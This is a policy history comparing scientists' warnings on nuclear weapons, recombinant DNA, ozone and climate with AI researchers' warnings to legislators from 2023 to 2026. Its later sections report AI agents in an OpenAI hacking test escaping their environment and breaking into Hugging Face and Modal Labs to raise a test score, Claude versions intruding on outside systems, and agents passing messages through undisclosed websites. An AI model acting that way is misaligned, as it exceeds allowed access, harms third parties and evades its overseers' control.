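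Roosevelt heard about the bomb twice, two years apart, and made a large commitment only after he had estimates of the bomb's weight, an aircraft that could carry it and a date when it would be ready. The bomb took four years instead of the predicted two, and fears of a German bomb proved largely mistaken, but the British had produced a plan specific enough for engineers to check.

### A report and a petition in 1945

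By June 1945 Germany had surrendered, and some of the scientists who had worked on the bomb wanted to prevent its use on Japanese cities. Seven of them, including Szilard and the Nobel laureate James Franck, worked at the project's laboratory in Chicago. In *The Franck Report*, a secret document dated 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise attack on Japan would shock other countries and could ruin the chances of an agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

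They also predicted that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years later.

The officials in charge had already made up their minds. On 6 June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Truman that the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson, recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The committee's scientific panel of Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton also considered how the US should first use the weapon. In its *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), the panel recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand, but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee agreed with the panel on 21 June. According to the Nuclear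 Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report.

Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers addressed *A Petition to the President of the United States* to Truman on 17 July. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it through an Army officer to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves had long disliked Szilard and kept the petition until August. The Nuclear Museum reports that Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret and neither Stimson nor Truman received it.

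Szilard had far better evidence in 1945 than in 1939, but his request was much harder to grant. He had first wanted a president to begin a small research project, and six years later he wanted another president to hold back a weapon that might end a war, after the government had employed about 130,000 people to build it. Secrecy also left him no legal way to go to Congress or the press, so he depended on people whose plans he opposed to deliver his message. A better way to deliver it might not have changed the decision, since four physicists senior to him had considered a demonstration of the weapon and rejected the idea.

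### The atomic scientists go to Congress

After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, the scientists were famous and could argue in public. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article that called them "awesome creatures". The scientists soon opposed the May–Johnson bill, which Truman supported on 3 October when he asked Congress to set up a commission for atomic energy. The bill gave the military a strong role and threatened up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy.

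Many scientists in Chicago and at the project's plant in Oak Ridge feared that the Army would keep control of their research and stop them from publishing it. They founded a federation in November and lobbied Congress and the press. According to Time's *The Atomic Age*, a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" began to rewrite the bill. Senator Arthur Vandenberg delayed the bill in the Senate, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support.

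The scientists found an ally in Brien McMahon, a first-term senator who chaired a new special committee on atomic energy. Its scientific adviser, the physicist Edward Condon, could help it judge what witnesses said. On 6 December Morrison (1945), in *Atomic Energy*, testified about the bomb as a physicist from Los Alamos, where scientists had designed it. Two weeks later McMahon introduced a bill that put civilians in charge of atomic energy. In February Truman (1946) urged McMahon's committee to pass a law "with utmost speed". He signed the bill on 1 August, ten months after he had asked for legislation.

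The scientists had two advantages that Szilard had lacked. Truman needed some law to replace the wartime arrangements, so the scientists only had to change what it contained. They were also warning about the text of a bill, so a senator could read who would sit on the commission and what the penalties were, without having to trust the scientists' forecast of a new technology.

In *Our History*, FAS describes itself as instrumental in passing the act. The timing supports this, but Vandenberg and McMahon also had their own reasons to challenge the Army's bill. The scientists didn't get everything they wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* links their views to McMahon's original bill, but Congress later tightened the bill's secrecy rules.

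The scientists failed in their larger aim of international control. In June 1946 the US proposed an international authority that would license and inspect nuclear projects. The Soviet Union wanted the US to give up its bombs before any such authority existed, while the US wanted the controls first. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and the arms race that Franck and colleagues had predicted was under way.

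### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result, a technique called recombinant DNA. The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so some biologists feared an altered strain might escape and spread disease. In 1973 Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll signed a letter on behalf of scientists at a conference, asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published another letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments.

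In October 1974 the government set up an advisory committee under the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. The following February, biologists met at Asilomar in California to draft safety rules, with a few lawyers, officials and journalists present. The NIH announced its guidelines on 23 June 1976, almost two years after Berg's letter. They required researchers to use physical barriers, such as sealed laboratories, and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the lab. Researchers who wanted NIH money had to comply, but private companies didn't.

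The biologists regulated themselves despite having very little evidence of harm. In *Testimony/California State Legislature*, Singer (1977) pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the experiments could produce a dangerous organism. The NIH could act on the possibility of harm because its leaders did not need to win a vote and many of the people they would regulate had asked for rules.

Legislators were less willing to leave the subject to biologists. Newspapers had paid little attention before Asilomar, but Time's *Doomsday* reports that they ran alarming headlines afterward, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. The law article *Germ line gene editing* quotes him as objecting that the scientists at Asilomar had made public policy "in private". The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about "a Frankenstein" crawling out of a laboratory, and Harvard and MIT paused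 their riskier experiments while a citizens' board studied them. In February 1977 the city council overruled the mayor and allowed the work under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

A federal law on recombinant DNA research seemed likely that spring, and the Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus that Congress would eventually pass one. One House subcommittee considered a bill that Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes as a two-year interim measure to apply the NIH's safety requirements to private as well as public research. Another held twelve days of hearings between March and September, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

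Neither the House bill nor Kennedy's own proposal became law, partly because the biologists changed their minds. By April 1977, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, Berg and others behind the original rules had concluded they had greatly overstated the danger. In June, 137 scientists at a conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill. Reason, a libertarian magazine, also opposed the bill, but later official assessments support its account of the science. The Congressional Research Service (1982) found that many people by then considered the early risk estimates exaggerated, and that the NIH had changed its guidelines several times in response.

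The biologists also had an interest in avoiding legal penalties, and they lobbied hard. Norton Zinder, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974, helped persuade New York's governor to veto a restrictive state bill in 1977. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that Kennedy put off action that September and that the federal legislation died in a House committee, partly because the committee's chairman and the subcommittee chairman shaping the bill disliked each other.

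### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they are stable and don't burn. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

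Molina and Rowland had inferred such a loss from laboratory chemistry and the amount of CFCs that industry produced, but nobody had yet measured one. They nevertheless called for a ban on CFCs in consumer sprays, held a press conference and testified to a House subcommittee in December 1974. UCI, their university, quotes Rowland as asking whether scientists who find an environmental danger don't have a responsibility "to actually do something about it".

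Companies that made CFCs replied that their products were safe and the theory unproven. The Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reports that some people at congressional hearings suggested Rowland was seeking publicity. In 1977 the president of one aerosol firm suggested that the KGB had organised the criticism of CFCs.

Federal agencies were slow to act on CFCs at first, as NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* shows. In June 1975 a government task force put off a decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported. In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected a legal request for a ban, citing insufficient evidence. But Oregon had already banned CFCs in sprays in June, and Johnson Wax, the fifth-largest US maker of aerosols, had announced it would stop using them.

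In September 1976 the academy confirmed the theory but advised the government to wait before regulating. A month later, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a phase-out anyway. On 17 March 1978, according to EBSCO, they and the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a ban on nonessential CFC sprays. Manufacturers had to stop making most of these sprays by December, less than five years after the *Nature* paper.

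Spray cans were an easy place to start cutting CFC use. They accounted for about half of the world's use in 1974, and some manufacturers had already begun to replace CFCs with cheaper hydrocarbons. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, solvents and foams, and their use in the last two was growing quickly.

International limits took much longer. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but not to cut CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two British colleagues published measurements of a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Science History Institute's *Mario Molina* puts the loss at as much as 35% compared with the 1960s and suggests that most of the world would not have listened to the warnings without this discovery.

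In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze CFC production and then cut it by half, and later agreements phased it out. The Antarctic measurements surely made this easier, but governments had taken some steps before anyone published evidence of the hole. The US had banned CFC sprays seven years earlier, and governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months earlier. The Montreal negotiators also reached agreement before scientists had settled what caused the hole.

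### James Hansen's testimony

The climate scientist James Hansen, who directed a NASA research institute in New York, testified to a Senate committee twice within eight months. *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)*, an encyclopedia article, describes coverage of his November 1987 testimony as relatively limited. His testimony on 23 June 1988 made headlines around the world.

By then, a severe drought was damaging American farms. Senator Tim Wirth had chosen a date when Washington was likely to be hot. His aide says in Grist's *A climate hero* that people might be thinking about the climate in hot weather. It was 101°F (38°C) that day, and Hansen testified in front of 15 television cameras.

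Hansen also made a bolder claim than other prominent climate scientists had made in public. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), he told the committee that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began, and that he could link the warming to the greenhouse effect with high confidence. He put the probability that such warming was accidental at 1%. Because the heat and the bolder claim coincided, we can't tell how much of the extra attention came from each.

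Hansen exploited the drought less than the setting suggests. The Associated Press (2018) report, written that day and republished thirty years later, opens with his view that global warming was not to blame for the drought. But he expected similar droughts to become more frequent.

Columbia Magazine reports that within weeks of Hansen's testimony, members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide and George H. W. Bush had promised international action if elected president. Bush won, but his administration was more cautious than his promise had suggested. In May 1989 Hansen testified to the Senate again and said that the White House budget office had changed his written statement to make his conclusions sound less certain.

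In 1992, the US joined a climate treaty that set no binding limits on its emissions. It never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits for wealthy countries. In 2010, almost 22 years after Hansen's testimony, federal agencies issued the first national greenhouse gas standards for cars. Congress has never passed a national cap on carbon dioxide.

### Four explanations that don't fit every case

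The table lists the warnings of 1939 and 1945 separately because the government responded to them so differently. Times start at the date of the warning, taken as Berg's 1974 letter for recombinant DNA and Truman's request to Congress for the atomic scientists' campaign.

| Warning | Route | Evidence at the time | First response | First binding national measure | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
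| Nuclear bombs, 1939 | Letter delivered by the president's friend | Plausible physics, no design | Committee, 11 weeks | None requested; $6,000 after 6 months, enlarged programme after 28 | A British plan, then war |
| Use of the bomb, 1945 | Secret report and petition | Strong on physics, uncertain on politics | Committee sided with other scientists, 10 days | None | Officials had already decided |
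| Military control of research, 1945 | Lobbying and testimony | Text of a bill | House committee rewrote the bill, weeks | Atomic Energy Act, 10 months | Public standing and allies in the Senate |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Journal letter and conference | No demonstrated harm | NIH committee, 3 months | NIH guidelines for research it funded, 23 months | Control of research grants |
| Ozone, 1974 | Paper, press and testimony | Chemistry, but no measured loss | House hearing, 6 months | US aerosol ban, 45 months | Substitutes and support from the academy |
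| Climate, 1988 | Televised testimony | Temperature records and models | Bills in Congress, weeks | Federal car standards, about 22 years | Powers under an older law |

The speed of a government's first response was a poor predictor of how soon a binding measure would follow. Hansen's warning prompted bills within weeks, while Molina and Rowland waited six months for a hearing. Yet the ban on CFC sprays followed their warning about 18 years faster than the car standards followed his. Strong evidence didn't guarantee a quick result either. Hansen had a century of temperature records, while the NIH adopted rules for a danger nobody had demonstrated.

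Fame helped scientists reach decision-makers but didn't reliably change their decisions. Einstein's name helped Sachs get Roosevelt's attention, though Sachs was also Roosevelt's friend, and four months after their meeting the result was $6,000 in funding. In 1945 a Nobel laureate's report had no visible effect. Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi, among the country's best-known physicists, thought the May–Johnson bill acceptable, but it failed. Few people outside their field had heard of Molina and Rowland when they began to call for a ban on CFCs.

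Visible events have a better record of getting governments to respond. Hiroshima gave the atomic scientists an audience, and the Antarctic ozone loss helped persuade governments to limit CFCs. But biologists got guidelines without an accident, and the US banned CFC sprays before anyone had observed the ozone loss that scientists had calculated. Vannevar Bush's staff had also begun to enlarge the uranium programme before Pearl Harbor, although the attack made it much easier to fund. The drought of 1988 put global warming on the front pages but did not lead to a law.

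The cost of the remedy best explains why governments responded differently to warnings about ozone and climate, but it doesn't explain the other cases. A company could change the gas in a can of hairspray in a few months, whereas burning less coal and oil would affect almost every industry. Yet Roosevelt was willing to pursue a bomb that would cost at least tens of millions of dollars, while Truman's advisers rejected a demonstration that would have needed only one bomb and an empty place to explode it. The House bill on recombinant DNA also failed, though it would mostly have extended rules that university laboratories already followed. Cost could be defined to include political objections, such as the concern that a demonstration might have prolonged the war. But if it includes everything a government doesn't want to do, the explanation fits any outcome and can't be used to predict how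 a government will respond.

Organised opposition helps explain why climate legislation failed, since companies that sold or burned fossil fuels had far more to lose than the makers of spray cans. But the chemical industry also fought the aerosol ban and lost, and the Army lost its fight against civilian control of atomic energy in 1946. No organised group opposed research on the bomb between 1939 and 1941, but the programme still lost time because one official left British reports in his safe. The biologists who had first raised the alarm about recombinant DNA were among the most influential opponents of the bills to regulate it.

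A combination of these explanations might fit better. But with only six outcomes to explain, anyone who tries enough combinations will find one that fits them all by chance.

How quickly officials acted depended partly on whether they already had the power to do so. Roosevelt could start uranium research with military money and without a vote in Congress. The NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and three agencies used general laws on drugs, chemicals and consumer products to ban CFC sprays. The 2010 car standards also relied on an older law, the Clean Air Act. Among the first binding measures, only the Atomic Energy Act was a new law, and Truman had asked for such a law before the scientists began their campaign.

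Officials who already have the power to act may choose not to, as Truman did in 1945 when he could have ordered a demonstration of the atomic bomb. Existing powers may also cover only part of the danger, as when the NIH's rules left out private companies. But an agency can revise its own rules more easily than Congress can amend a law, which helped once biologists concluded that they had been too worried.

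## How did AI researchers' warnings fare from 2023 to August 2026?

In 2023, no US agency had clear authority to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model, so researchers who wanted binding rules had to ask legislators for them. Over the next three years, senators invited them to several hearings and journalists covered them widely, but Congress passed none of the frontier-model rules they requested. They did better in California, where the legislature passed a strong bill in 2024 with their support. The governor vetoed it and signed a weaker one a year later.

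### Two hearings in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. He had thought general AI was decades away but had begun to expect it sooner. He put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Hinton got worldwide press coverage, but he wasn't promoting a bill that legislators could accept or reject.

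On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the statement on extinction risk that ControlAI later showed to British parliamentarians. Its single sentence called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it because it contained no recommendations for governments.

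Thirteen senators heard more specific proposals on 16 May at a hearing of a Judiciary subcommittee. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, shows that the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of a software clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT.

OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested licences and safety tests for models above a certain level of capability. Gary Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before release, as in a clinical trial, and perhaps an international research body for AI safety. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

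Marcus asked for strict oversight even though he thought AI was weak. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he told senators that AGI was not close and might be 50 years away. He worried that existing systems were unreliable, and described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. A senator could therefore support tests before release without believing that AI was improving quickly.

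The hearing also showed how easily a legislator can misread a warning. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier claim that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. He said his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world only after Marcus pointed out that he hadn't named it.

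Four senators from both parties supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Republican senator John Kennedy was more doubtful. HealthExec's *Heard on Capitol Hill* quotes him suggesting that many members of Congress didn't understand AI and might still regulate it in a harmful way.

At the subcommittee's hearing on 25 July, two academics testified beside Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records their requests:

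| Witness | Main warning | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In two to three years, AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks | Compulsory safety tests before release, and money to improve the tests |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Human-level AI might be only a few years or decades away | Licences, independent audits, and as much spending on safety as on capabilities |
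| Stuart Russell, University of California, Berkeley | Nobody knows how to keep control of machines more powerful than people | A national agency, recalls, and a shutdown switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves |

Amodei had called the biological danger a "substantial risk" if AI kept improving at the same rate. Blumenthal, who had read the witnesses' written testimony, said in his opening statement that several of them expected the most severe biological dangers in two years, possibly sooner. He used the earliest date and left out Amodei's condition about the rate of improvement.

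Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was more interested in who owned the technology. He spent much of his first round of questions on Google's stake in Anthropic, which he put at 10% or more. He also doubted that Congress would act, because he had heard plenty of talk about large technology companies and seen "absolutely zero movement" towards a Senate vote.

In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included licences, an independent oversight body and legal liability for AI companies. It closely matched what the witnesses had asked for. A year later, Blumenthal still described it as a draft.

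President Biden acted sooner because he could use an existing law. In October 2023 he issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial supplies for national defence, to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### The Senate's forums and the insiders

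Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings would teach senators about AI too slowly. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the public. More than 60 senators attended the first, where the speakers included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

At one of the last forums, on "doomsday scenarios", senators heard from Bengio and Russell, but also from Andrew Ng. Ng, a machine-learning researcher, considers such scenarios implausible and fears that rules based on them would damage open-source AI.

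In May 2024, Schumer's Senate group published a road map that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Bengio had testified ten months earlier and had asked for action within months. On the most serious risks, though, the group only asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it was, and work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. The road map was much more definite about research money, perhaps because both worried and sceptical researchers could support it.

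In September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee invited four people who had worked at AI companies or served on their boards. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher and a signer of the "Right to Warn" letter, said AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He also made a claim the subcommittee could check, testifying that for long periods security flaws would have let him and hundreds of other employees steal OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Hendrix, 2024, in *Transcript*).

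Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, was less certain. She said many people inside the companies expected AGI in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough for safety, she replied that the answer depended on how quickly its research progressed. Blumenthal again chose the earliest figure and called one to three years "the latest prediction".

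Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, talked more about existing harms, such as biased systems and deepfakes. Saunders told the senators that the witnesses had different concerns but could agree on remedies. Three of them asked for better whistleblower protection, and eight months later Chuck Grassley introduced his bill on the subject. The hearing may have helped, though employees had been making the same request publicly since June 2024.

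### Letters about SB 1047

Researchers came closest to a strong law in California. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to test for dangerous capabilities, write safety plans and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the state's attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

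On 7 August, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor and the leaders of the legislature in support of SB 1047. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and presented its lack of a licensing regime as a reason to pass it. A year earlier, Bengio and Russell had told the US Senate that they wanted licences.

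Employees of AI companies published their own letter on 9 September. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their warning that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. Hinton signed this letter too, as did Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in May after complaining that it neglected safety. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

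The best-known researcher to oppose the bill was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose work on image recognition helped start the current AI boom. She argued in *Fortune* that the bill would harm California's AI industry, especially smaller developers. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that he respected her work but considered the bill a "light touch" and its requirements easy to meet.

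Members of Congress used this disagreement to oppose the bill. Fortune (2024) reports that Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, sided with Li and called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed." In a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), eight other House Democrats from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which they called "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks." They said it neglected demonstrable harms, and that methods for measuring and reducing AI's dangers were "still in their infancy."

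Amodei and Toner had accepted that the science was immature but drawn the opposite conclusion from the House members. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that tests couldn't yet detect every bad behaviour, so the government should require tests and pay to improve them. In 2024, Toner restated the companies' position as an admission that they didn't know how to make their systems safe but wanted the public to trust them anyway. The House members' objection was still reasonable, because if nobody knows which test shows that a model is safe, a legal duty to test may produce paperwork without much safety.

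NetChoice, a trade group, and its allies went further, calling the harms "entirely theoretical". Their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) cited academic research as proof that language models posed no existential threat because they couldn't acquire new skills on their own. That research tested existing models, while SB 1047 mainly concerned more powerful future ones. People can also misuse a model even if it can't acquire new skills on its own.

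Attention to future dangers probably did not reduce attention to present ones in that session. Besides SB 1047, California's legislature passed many bills about present harms, more than a dozen of which Newsom signed within a month. Harris told the Senate on 17 September that he had helped write two California bills on deepfakes and elections. Newsom signed three bills on that subject the same day, though a federal judge later struck down two of them.

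Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller ones could be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules to take account of how people used a model, for example in critical decisions or with sensitive data.

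In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi didn't believe the governor would have signed a broader bill. He pointed out that Newsom had recently worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI developers, and thought lobbying or presidential ambitions better explained the veto. Nobody can prove Newsom's motive, but the law he signed a year later gives Zvi's doubt some support, since it too covers only the largest models.

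### State laws in 2025

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li would help California develop better rules, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

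Wiener used the report to expand a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It left out SB 1047's compulsory shutdown switch and special rules on liability. Companies found the new bill much easier to accept because it mainly required disclosure.

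Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig also supported SB 813, another California bill, under which independent bodies would have set and checked safety standards for AI. *The Merits of SB 813*, which they and others signed, called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet", but California did not enact it in 2025.

After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, the ban's supporters tried and failed to add a similar one to the annual defence bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

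Amodei had publicly opposed the ten-year ban, but researchers deserve little credit for its defeat. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors had objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the final effort to remove it, wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians. Senators with no view on superintelligence could vote against the ban because they didn't want Washington to overrule their states.

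### A resignation and a letter in 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's post received about a million views in 48 hours. Leike's 2024 resignation post had received 6.1 million. Like Hinton, Sharma didn't attach his warning to a bill, and it seems to have drawn no notable legislative response.

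On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had broken into a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

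A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the government to prepare a way to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

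Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures from AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta on 29 July. By 2 August, Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start a rival.

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor, so an executive can sincerely ask for the government's help in slowing everyone down and still refuse to go first. The letter is good evidence that many people who build frontier models take very rapid progress seriously, but weaker evidence of how likely they think it is, because they could have signed as a precaution. The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of the companies' employees agreed.

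Congress had passed nothing in response to the letter by the end of August. It had had only a month, most of which it spends in recess, and the letter named no bill that members could support. The AI Kill Switch Act, which was already before the House, resembled a proposal Russell had made to the Senate three years earlier, but there is no sign that its sponsors got the idea from him.

### What became law

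In September 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen said in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* that the US had no comprehensive federal regulation of AI and no agency capable of investigating serious AI incidents. Congress had passed one notable law on a harm that AI makes worse, but it concerned sexual images. The main laws on frontier models came from elsewhere:

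| Law | Main requirement | Researchers' contribution |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks | Many gave advice, but so did companies and governments |
| US Take It Down Act, 2025 | Platforms remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes | Victims and their families led the campaign |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Li, Cuéllar and Chayes led the report it drew on |
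| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Hinton and Bengio supported it, with unclear effect |

At the hearing in July 2023, Blumenthal credited Russell's publications and testimony with helping to shape the EU's law. But he said this while introducing Russell as a witness, when compliments are customary, and he didn't name a provision that Russell had influenced.

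The evidence of researchers' influence is much better for SB 53 because there is a written record. Newsom appointed the experts, they published recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener put several of them into his bill. The researchers who had warned most loudly may have contributed indirectly, since Newsom promised new rules when he vetoed SB 1047, which they had supported. After the veto, Wiener's office argued that the debate had already forced AI companies to be specific about the protections they could offer. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, influenced its replacement more directly than Hinton or Bengio did, because Newsom had asked for her advice.

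## What happened after a researcher's resignation in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, and by early December some of them had written the strongest federal AI bills so far, though none had become law. Coxon's resignation may not explain all of this, because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months before he resigned, and a national election was due two months after.

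### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a large group of agents. The agents were supposed to stay inside the test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

Within days, Anthropic disclosed that three versions of Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it could no longer rule out that its next model, Astra, would reach the "Critical" threshold for dangerous hacking ability. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the week Coxon resigned, six research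 groups said OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten other, previously undisclosed websites.

A legislator could take the attack seriously without believing any forecast about superintelligence, because it had already happened to a company. Some members of Congress acted on it before they had heard of Coxon. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced their AI Kill Switch Act in July. A supporter of the bill quoted by Lieu's office said that developers who could shut down their agents would release products faster, nearly the opposite of what Coxon wanted. Hindustan Times reports that, the week before Coxon resigned, Lieu and Bill Foster met Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to discuss a select committee on AI.

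The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which employees of AI companies published that July, also led to a bill. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the letter. The bill would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI, track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

### What Coxon and his colleagues claimed

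Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* (2026) describes as the phase that gives a model its basic knowledge. He did most of that work at OpenAI and only the last four months at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) nevertheless attributes his resignation to what he saw in three years at "the lab".

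"Do not underestimate the power of this technology," he wrote on X. He predicted that AI systems would soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to transform any field overnight. Most readers had no way to test this prediction. In his most widely quoted sentence, he wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by about 2030.

According to NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026), he criticised both of his employers. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but had convinced themselves that they had to keep racing because a less careful company would do so anyway. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers admit to more fear in private than in public, though NDTV Profit notes that nobody can independently verify this.

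Coxon wanted AI companies to agree to slow down, and suggested that this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He addressed his closing remarks to researchers still working at the companies, not to members of Congress.

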